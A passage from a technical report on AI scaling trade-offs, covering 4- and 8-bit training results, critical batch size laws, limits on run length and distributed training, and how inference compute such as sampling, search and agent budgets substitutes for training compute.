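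The division may be less clear-cut in a language model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that 4-bit integers did as well as 4-bit floating-point numbers when each small block of values shared a scale, and slightly better when the blocks were large. Frantar and colleagues also found that they could describe their integer models well by treating a constant share of the parameters as effective, and this reduced the effective parameter count far less than in Kumar and colleagues' fit.

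### Large runs in 8 and 4 bits

Training in 8 bits has become common since Kumar and colleagues' paper. Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a large model trained mostly in 8 bits, as evidence that training at this precision barely reduces a model's quality. The prediction that 16 bits is more than a model needs has therefore held up well.

Nvidia tested the less favourable prediction for 4 bits in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. It trained a 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1 percent of the 8-bit model's for most of training, but the gap widened to slightly over 1.5 percent towards the end, as the learning rate fell. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and the 8-bit model scored 62.62. On code, the scores were 56.7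 and 59.5 percent, though Nvidia suspects that noise in the tests accounts for some of this difference.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues' constants predict a gap of about 1.2 percent between 4 and 16 bits for a model of this size, trained on this much text with blocks of 16. The measured gap is close to that, even though their law came from models with at most 1 billion parameters and Nvidia's baseline used 8 bits, not 16. Sun and colleagues' early turning point is harder to reconcile with this run. For the loss to keep falling up to 10 trillion tokens, the turning point would have to rise 25-fold from 0.4 trillion for a model only 12 times as large.

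None of these runs used 4 bits throughout. Nvidia kept about 15 percent of the 12-billion-parameter model's layers, mostly those at the end, in 16 bits because training broke down when every layer was in 4 bits. It also used stochastic rounding, in which 2.35 becomes 3 35 percent of the time and 2 otherwise, so that errors average out. Before rounding, it mixed the numbers together to spread outliers across many values.

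Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several such methods. After 1 trillion tokens, the loss was less than 1.2 percent higher than with 16-bit training for a dense model with 8 billion parameters, and less than 0.81 percent higher for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. When they put every layer of the dense model in 4 bits, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then broke down. The ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens. Most of the scaling laws come from runs shorter than that, so they could easily fail to account for problems that appear late in training.

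The largest public test of 4-bit training is Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A full 16-bit run for comparison would have been too expensive, so at three points Nvidia branched off a copy and trained it in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. The average gap in loss was below 0.4 percent, less than in smaller models. The comparison is indirect because the 16-bit copies started from the 4-bit run. Still, any lasting error seems to be small in this model.

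A small gap in loss may also not affect task scores. Near the end of training *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a smaller model in the same family, Nvidia switched a copy from its 4-bit method to 8 bits for 1.6 trillion tokens. The copy's loss improved but its task scores did not, and Nvidia kept the version trained with the 4-bit method throughout.

### Whether the predicted optimum has held

The evidence favors Kumar and colleagues' optimum of 7 to 8 bits over 16 bits, but not clearly over 4. A rough calculation for Agrusa and colleagues' dense model shows that the choice between 4 bits and 7 to 8 is close. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a loss gap of 1.2 percent at 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens is equivalent to losing about a third of the parameters, which leaves an effective share of 0.68. Kumar and colleagues' constants give an effective share of 0.19.

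If 15 percent of the multiplications stay in 16 bits and the rest run four times as fast, the whole job runs 2.8 times as fast. Multiplying this by 0.68 gives a gain of about 1.9 times over 16-bit training, compared with about 1.7 times for 8 bits by either study's figures. On a chip that runs 4-bit multiplications six times as fast, the gain would be about 2.3 times. The advantage of 4 bits over 8 is small and depends on the chip. It could disappear, because the Chinchilla constants come from different text and a different kind of model, and 8-bit training may lose less than either study's figures imply.

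The best precision depends on the hardware and the training method as well as the model. Kim, Saha and colleagues account for the chip's speed and choose the precision of each layer separately, so they usually end up with a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit layers.

### A gain with a floor

The gain from lower precision is limited, however good the methods become. In these laws, a parameter is worth at most one 16-bit parameter, so if the compute an operation takes is proportional to its bits, going from 16 bits to 4 is worth at most four times the compute. By Frantar and colleagues' measurements, the largest gain is a factor of 3.0, at 4 bits. A developer who already trains in 8 bits can gain only a further factor of about 1.7.

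Better chips would raise the limit but not remove it. If the hardware resources needed for multiplication were proportional to the square of the number of bits, the same measurements would imply an optimum of 2 bits and a roughly 18-fold gain. Layers that need high precision impose a tighter limit. If 15 percent of the computation has to stay in 16 bits, the whole job can't run more than 6.7 times as fast, even if the rest takes no time.

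Memory savings have a similar limit. When only the weights are in low precision, Frantar and colleagues find that a model of equal loss can be 3.7 times smaller in memory at 4 bits, 5.6 times at 2 bits and 7.5 times at 1 bit. Going below 1 bit per parameter requires leaving some parameters out.

Pretraining computation is growing about fourfold a year, so a threefold gain from precision is less than one year of growth, and a developer can get it only once. By contrast, adding parameters and text together keeps lowering the loss towards its floor.

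## Training for longer against training on more chips

"Training for longer" can mean training on more new text, which makes up for a smaller model, or repeating old text, which makes up for a shortage of new text. Both take more operations. It can also mean spreading the same operations over more days on fewer chips, which is the exchange this section covers. A developer can easily slow a run down this way, but adding chips speeds it up only to a point, because each training step has to wait for the one before.

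### Steps and batches

Each training step processes a batch of text, calculates the gradient (the direction in which to move each parameter to lower the loss), and moves all the parameters a little in that direction. Chips can split a batch, each calculating the gradient for its own part, and then average the results. Twice as many chips can therefore process a batch twice as large in about the same time. Whether that halves the number of steps depends on how much a larger batch improves each step.

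The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate, like a poll of a few voters. Doubling a small batch removes much of the noise and allows a step nearly twice as useful. When the batch is already huge, the estimate is almost exact and doubling it achieves little. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. For a step of size ε with a batch of B examples, the expected fall in loss is roughly

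εg − ½ε²(h + v/B)

Here g measures how steep the loss is, h how fast the slope changes along the gradient, and v how much harm the noise from a single example does. Averaging over the batch shrinks that harm to v/B. The best step size is g/(h + v/B), and with that step the loss falls by

(g²/2h) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = v/h

With an unlimited batch, the fall is g²/2h and the run needs the fewest possible steps, S_min. With a batch of B, each step makes only 1/(1 + B_noise/B) as much progress, so the run needs

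S = S_min × (1 + B_noise/B)

The number of examples processed, which McCandlish and colleagues call E, is B times S, or S_min × (B + B_noise). Its minimum, E_min, is S_min × B_noise, which very small batches approach. Dividing by that minimum gives E/E_min = 1 + B/B_noise, and combining the two results gives

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. In the table, the chips and days are invented, and each chip always handles the same amount of text per step:

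| Batch size relative to critical | Examples relative to minimum | Steps relative to minimum | Chips | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1.01 | 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1/10 | 1.1 | 11 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 | 100,000 | 1.1 |

Well below the critical size, a tenth of the chips can do the same training in about ten times as long. Training on 100 chips instead of 1,000 takes 9.2 times as many days and 8 percent fewer operations. Above the critical size, adding chips no longer shortens training in proportion. Training on 100,000 chips instead of 10,000 saves less than a day and takes 5.5 times as many operations.

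A developer with few chips can keep the same batch size by processing the batch in several parts and adding up the gradients before updating the parameters. In the third row, 1,000 chips could then do exactly the same training in 20 days.

McCandlish and colleagues admit that the derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", including that the step size is chosen perfectly. They tested the result on eight tasks, and it fitted most runs well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a simple image model to at least 10 million observations for an agent playing the video game Dota 2. It typically grew tenfold or more during a run, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise does not.

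### How the critical batch size grows

For language models, the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training text. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each batch size took to reach a target loss. With model size fixed, the critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, but making the model eight times larger with the amount of text fixed raised it by only about 20 percent.

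Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, confirmed this with about 400 models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. Their fit, in tokens, is

critical batch size ≈ 96 × D^0.462

where D is the smallest number of tokens that reaches the target loss. The exponent in Zhang and colleagues' fit was 0.47, even though they used different text and a different training schedule. They also defined the critical size differently, as the batch that needs 20 percent more text than the ideal. After converting to the 2018 definition, Bergsma and colleagues found that the two constants differed by 19 percent.

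For 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Chinchilla, the law gives a critical batch size of about 39 million tokens and a minimum of about 35,000 training steps. Ten times as much text raises the critical batch size only 2.9 times, so the minimum number of steps rises about 3.5 times. Using more chips can therefore offset part of the growth in training text, but larger runs still need more sequential steps.

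One of Bergsma and colleagues' experiments shows the exchange at a fixed amount of computation. They trained a model with 610 million parameters on about 12 billion tokens with different batch sizes, adjusting the weight decay for each:

| Tokens per step | Steps | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 million | 94,000 | 2.579 |
| 0.52 million | 23,000 | 2.563 |
| 2.1 million | 5,900 | 2.592 |
| 8.3 million | 1,500 | 2.733 |
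| 17 million | 730 | 2.891 |

The smallest batch did slightly worse than the next one up. The 2018 formula can't explain this, since it implies that the most efficient batch is a single example. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, avoids this problem by replacing the Chinchilla formula's data term with two terms, one that shrinks as the batch grows and one that shrinks as the number of steps grows. Each amount of text D then has a best batch size, which grows as D^0.57 and doesn't depend on model size. Batches within a roughly fourfold range waste at most 5 percent of the compute. The law is less reliable for other purposes. On one of its two datasets, it puts the loss that no model can remove at about zero, which is impossible for real text.

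A tight deadline also changes the best split between parameters and text. Smaller models take less time per step, and the extra text they need raises the critical batch size, so more chips can work on each step. When Bergsma and colleagues used large batches, their 266-million-parameter models trained on 80 tokens per parameter needed less time and computation than their 610-million-parameter models trained on 20. The smaller models' speed advantage assumes that chips share the work only by dividing the batch. If chips could also divide the work on each token without delay, a large model trained on little text would be faster, though it would take more computation.

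### Newer measurements and methods

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size at different points within a run. They trained each of several saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion more tokens at various batch sizes. They took the critical size to be the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses with smaller batches. It started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models.

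Developers had used the noise scale to estimate the critical batch size with little compute, but it was too low by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats it only as a useful intuition.

Because small batches are enough early in training, a developer can start with a small batch size and increase it as training proceeds. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way in 43 percent fewer steps, with a slightly lower loss than the original run. It isn't clear how the plateau they found in the critical batch size fits with the square-root growth in the other two studies. If the critical size stops growing, the number of steps will have to rise in proportion to the amount of training text, and very large runs will be harder to speed up than Bergsma and colleagues' law suggests.

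A different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, could raise the limit. Most of these measurements used Adam or its variant AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that a newer optimizer, Muon, still trains models well at much larger batch sizes than AdamW does. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) uses another recent method. In its tests on 10.4 billion tokens of text, batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens gave losses within 0.001 of each other, and 2 million tokens came within 0.004. In Bergsma and colleagues' experiment, with a similar amount of text, a batch of 2.1 million tokens raised the loss by 0.029. The critical batch size therefore depends on the training method as well as the text, and may rise as methods improve.

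### When more chips make the model worse

When training repeats the same text, a larger batch can make the model worse, even when time is short. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models for many epochs on 1 billion unique tokens. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best batch was about 260,000 tokens, which gave a loss of 2.977. A batch eight times larger gave 3.124, even with the number of epochs tuned separately. The noise in small batches probably acts as regularisation.

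With a deadline equal to 8,000 of the experiment's standard steps, a large batch on 64 chips gave the best result. With a deadline of 32,000 steps, a small batch on 16 chips did better than a large batch on 64. Given the longer deadline, a developer who is short of training text can therefore get a better model in the same time with a quarter of the chips.

Training with small batches for many epochs takes a long time. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion unique tokens, would need about 214 epochs and 340 million steps to get close to its lowest loss. At 2.1 seconds per step, that would take 6,144 H100 chips 22.6 years. Min calls the figure illustrative because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which stopped at 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion unique tokens.

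### How fast a run can go

Once a larger batch no longer helps, a developer can still speed up each step by dividing the model among chips. Different chips can hold different layers, different experts or parts of the same matrix. But each chip then does less arithmetic and spends more time exchanging numbers with the others. In Min's simulation of the 70-billion-parameter model, dividing the model among eight times as many chips made training only 3.75 times as fast, and dividing it further did not make it any faster.

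Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how far adding chips can shorten a training run. When the speed of moving data is the bottleneck, the share of a cluster's capacity that does useful work falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Halving the time then takes about 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips, compared with twice as many in a smaller run. For a three-month run on chips like the H100, they estimate that this bottleneck starts to matter at about 10²⁸ operations. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴, less than a thousandth of that.

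At larger scales, delay sets a minimum time for each training step. A model's layers have to run one after another, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that one matrix multiplication and the communication it requires take at least about 9 microseconds. Their simplified model has 100 layers, each with two multiplications in the forward pass and two stages in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips there are.

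Three months is long enough for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model could train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and training it would take 6ND, or 2.3 × 10³¹, operations. This is the largest possible three-month run under these assumptions. The time available limits both the tokens and the matching number of parameters, so the largest possible run grows with the square of its duration, and halving the time reduces the maximum computation to a quarter.

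The limit is just as sensitive to the batch size. If 40 million tokens per step worked as well as 4 million, the largest possible run would be a hundred times larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate assumes that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute, an exponent of about 0.17. Under Bergsma and colleagues' law, the exponent would be about 0.23 if the amount of training text grows as the square root of compute. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise the limit, as would faster connections, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that these could raise it at most a hundredfold.

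### How long a run is worth continuing

No similar physical limit applies to slow training, but very long runs are wasteful because hardware and methods keep improving. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* argues that a developer who starts later can overtake one who started early by using better chips and algorithms.

Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date, and each year of progress multiplies what a given budget can achieve by e^g. A run that starts x years before the deadline gets x years of computation, but with methods and chips that are x years old by the end. Its result is proportional to

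x × e^(−gx)

which is highest at x = 1/g. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a post that tests Epoch's model, shows how much the answer depends on the kinds of progress included. Hardware progress alone, with g = 0.281, gives a maximum of 42.6 months.

Epoch AI later used estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. The combined rate of progress is then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the longest sensible run is 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the longest sensible run would be 5.7 months.

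These rates also show when a developer with few chips should wait. Suppose a run takes three months on a large cluster and 30 months on a cluster a tenth the size. A developer who can afford only the smaller cluster could start now and finish in 30 months, or wait about 11 months, buy newer chips for the same money, use better algorithms and finish in another 8.6 months. Waiting produces an equally good model about 10 months sooner. If the developer can't replace the chips and gains only from better algorithms, the best plan is to wait 11 months and train for another 11.

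Near the optimum, the result is fairly insensitive to the length of the run. By the same formula, a run of twice the ideal length achieves 74 percent of the best result for its deadline, and one of half the length achieves 82 percent. Developers can also add new chips partway through a run. According to a reply published with the post, in practice they mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing later, but about a year is still a rough upper bound.

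Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, training time would reach the limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs reach the limit, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

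### Training across distant sites

More chips require more electricity, and a single site may not be able to supply it. Developers can reduce the power they need by training for longer. A three-month run that draws 10 gigawatts would need only about 3.5 if it lasted 8.6 months. They can also divide the run among several data centres.

Sites 4,000 kilometres apart can't efficiently exchange data at every layer of a model. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre, over 2,000 times the 9-microsecond minimum for a matrix multiplication inside a cluster. The sites can instead each hold a full copy of the model and divide the batch, since they then need to communicate only once per step, and steps in large runs can take seconds.

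The amount of data that has to be transferred is a bigger problem. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that when there are many copies of the model, each has to receive about two numbers per parameter at every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 16-bit numbers, that is 280 gigabytes. At one step every ten seconds, each site would need a connection of about 220 gigabits per second.

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) reduces this by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fits scaling laws to the method that account for the number of copies and the time between exchanges. To the researchers' surprise, the laws predicted that in many settings DiLoCo would reach a lower loss than ordinary training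 on the same number of tokens. Further runs confirmed this while cutting communication by a factor of over 100. In the example above, that would reduce the connection speed needed to about 2 gigabits per second.

The maximum size of such runs depends on who owns the sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. For a company, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 10 gigawatts would power about 7 million chips. In three months they could do roughly 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect data movement to start slowing even a single cluster at about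 that scale. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Pooling computers that belong to different owners is harder. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a commentary on regulation, lists open questions about how many sites can take part, how far apart they can be and whether different kinds of chips can work together. It adds that a count of operations at one data centre covers only that site's share of a training run, so the total has to come from the developer or from adding up the counts from every site.

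## Computation at the time of use against computation in training

A developer who can't afford a larger or longer training run can have the finished model do more computation on each question instead. Unlike more training, which improves all the model's answers, this extra computation has to be repeated for each one. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much more computation the less trained model needs per answer and how many answers it has to give.

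### Ways to spend inference compute

The most familiar way to add computation at the time of use is to let a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Each token of reasoning takes about two operations per active parameter, and the model can build on every step it has already written. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length.

A developer can also sample many answers to one question. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so its answers vary. The developer can then select an answer by taking the most common one, scoring them with a second model trained to do so, or running an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program.

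Search chooses among unfinished answers. In one version, a scoring model rates several possible next steps and the main model continues only from the best of them. Game-playing programs do something similar when they look several moves ahead.

Agent runs use the most computation. A surrounding program lets the model run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, often over millions of tokens.

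Separate samples can run in parallel on different chips, so generating a hundred can take little longer than generating one. But reasoning steps and agent actions have to run in sequence, so a hundred times as many take roughly a hundred times as long.

### Exchange rates from board games to language models

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made an early measurement of how training compute can replace compute during play, using Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and then varied the size of the search during play. On a 9 × 9 board, a model with ten times the training compute needed about a fifteenth of the compute during play to reach the same strength. This trade-off ended when the search had shrunk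 to a single position. More search could replace training only up to a point, because each model's strength levelled off as its search grew.

Jones had expected much less computation during play to be enough to replace training, and suggested why it can do so at all. A search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position the model might meet.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) looked at five techniques, including search, repeated sampling and overtraining. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, is that each technique can cut either training or inference compute about tenfold if the other rises somewhat more than tenfold. With repeated sampling, AlphaCode, a programming system, could have matched its performance with a tenth of the training compute and about 30 times the inference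 compute. Where a computer can check answers with little compute, they thought a millionfold increase in inference might replace a thousandfold increase in training.

In one example, they estimated that a model a tenth of Chinchilla's size could match it with 100 times the training compute. This now looks too optimistic, because under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the smallest model that could match Chinchilla is 1/6.8 of its size.

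Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on both studies and concludes that multiplying inference compute by 10 often improves performance as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 3 to 10. This holds only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten according to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared the two uses of compute directly in a language model. Suppose a developer can train a model with M times as many parameters on the same text. Both its training and its use then take M times the compute. To bring a small model up to the same total, the developer can multiply its inference compute by

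M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime, before any extra sampling, divided by the number it trained on. The 3 is there because a training token takes three times as many operations as a generated one. With M = 14, the three values of R that Snell and colleagues tested give:

| Generated tokens per training token (R) | Inference compute available to the small model, relative to a single answer |
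|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

A developer who expects little use can make hundreds of attempts per question with a smaller model, using the computation that training a larger one would have taken. If the model is used heavily, these attempts use up most of the computation saved.

The small model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and the questions came from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 tries. For each level, they chose the best way to use the compute, either revising earlier answers or searching with a scoring model. This approach needed as few as a quarter of the samples required by always drawing independent answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

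On easy and intermediate problems, the small model with extra inference compute generally beat the one 14 times larger, especially when R, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, was low. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped very little and the larger model was usually better. If the small model almost never solved a problem, it still failed after many attempts.

The comparison favours the small model in some ways. The larger model gave a single answer with no extra inference compute, and the compute count leaves out the 2,048 tries used to sort each problem. Snell and colleagues also had to fine-tune the small model to revise its answers, because models at the time were bad at this.

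Later work found larger gains on the same kind of problem. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using search and a scoring model, beat a 405-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems. The best method again depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem, so the result doesn't mean that inference compute can generally make up for a 405-fold difference in size.

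### Evidence from newer models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published scores of many models on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million inference tokens to reach the score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. The paper reports this difference in tokens as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, close to Jones's 15.

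The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Jones counted computation, whereas this comparison is in tokens. A model with less training compute is usually smaller, so it uses fewer operations per token. If both groups were compute-optimal, the models with less training compute would be about 3.2 times smaller, and the ratio in operations would be only about 4.5. The models also came from different developers and used different methods, which could raise or lower the figure.

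A cleaner comparison uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token also raised its score 5.15 times as much as it raised the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which was easier for the smaller model, the smaller model gained more per token. Inference compute was a poorer substitute for training compute when the task was harder, as in Snell and colleagues' experiment.

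In every release period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after some number of tokens. Newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores stop improving.

### Why repeated sampling needs a reliable check

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and coverage is the average of this probability over all problems.

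An invented example shows why coverage often rises steadily with each tenfold increase in samples. Suppose a third of the problems have a success rate of one in 10 per sample, a third one in 100 and a third one in 1,000. Coverage is then 25 percent with 10 samples, 58 percent with 100 and 88 percent with 1,000, because each increase is enough to solve most of another group of problems.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent with one attempt. The share of competitive programming problems that a model with 2 billion parameters solved at least once rose from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000. But eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect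 this is because they were trained on less code.

Coverage is useful only if something can pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. A set of tests can do this for software, and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematics. Ordinary mathematics problems had no such check. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its coverage on them from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.44 percent with 10,000, but the accuracy of the best method of choosing an answer, by vote or scoring model, rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

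Voting stops helping because more samples only make the most common answer more certain to win. If a model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, a large enough vote will almost always pick the wrong one.

An imperfect checker has a similar limit. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Among 10,000 samples, it accepts 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones. Picking one of the accepted answers at random gives a right answer about 9 percent of the time, and drawing a million samples doesn't change that.

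*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model, sampling more answers beats training on more data if the scorer is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Even when a perfect checker can pick out correct answers, the best way to divide inference compute between model size and number of samples depends on the task. Brown and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, using the same total number of operations for each. On three sets of mathematics problems, the smaller model, which could generate more samples, had higher coverage, meaning that it solved a larger share of problems in at least one sample. On competitive programming, the larger model almost always did better.

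### Agents with larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how agents perform with far more computation than most tests allow. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests, with up to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also used earlier results from AISI's cybersecurity tests, which allowed up to 100 million tokens. When an agent's working text grew too long, a summary replaced the older part so that the run could continue.

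The average gains beyond the largest budget in common use were:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
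| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software tests rose little because the tests' usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that these scores rose about 25 percent when the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 600 times larger barely changed the score. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

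These curves also depend on checking answers. The agents could submit many answers, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any was right, even when the agent got no feedback on which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most tests.

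McFadyen and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of tokens, ten shorter attempts covered 60.6 percent of Humanity's Last Exam, while one long attempt covered 41.7 percent. On FrontierMath, the difference was less than 3 points, and the three newest models they tested from late 2025 onwards, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did worse when they split the budget. Newer models generally gained less from separate attempts and more from one long run.

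Two other studies of agents found diminishing returns. In one, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but more slowly towards the end. The study used Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means winning ten games for every one lost. An agent would gain the same lead by making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best. At the largest budgets, all four systems were gaining less than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so separate attempts would have gained more, given a perfect way to pick the best one.

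*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the performance of ten leading models levelled off in long runs, and that parallel runs were limited because the agents could not pick out their own correct answers. The study excluded methods that summarise earlier work. AISI used such methods, which may be one reason its agents kept improving for longer.

### How the budget changes measured progress

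Testing with a small token budget understates a newer model's abilities more than an older one's. In AISI's set of short cybersecurity tasks, about 8 percent took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. Across 289 cybersecurity and software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew in proportion to human working time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens. As a result, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

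AISI tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For the leading models on its cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months, so using 20 times the inference compute lengthened the horizon about as much as a year of progress in models.

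The measured rate of AI progress depends on how many tokens models may use during testing. For models released over the year that AISI studied, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Two evaluators who test the same models with different budgets can therefore disagree about how fast AI is improving as well as how good it is. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably, and that they use fewer tokens only on some tests.

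### The cost for a few users and for many

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Generating each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. If the model answers a question with 100 samples of 1,000 tokens each, it generates 100,000 tokens and uses 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. About 300 million such answers take as much computation as the whole training run.

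How soon that happens depends on the number of users. If each asks ten questions a day:

| Users | Time until use equals training |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82 years |
| 1 million | 30 days |
| 1 billion | 43 minutes |

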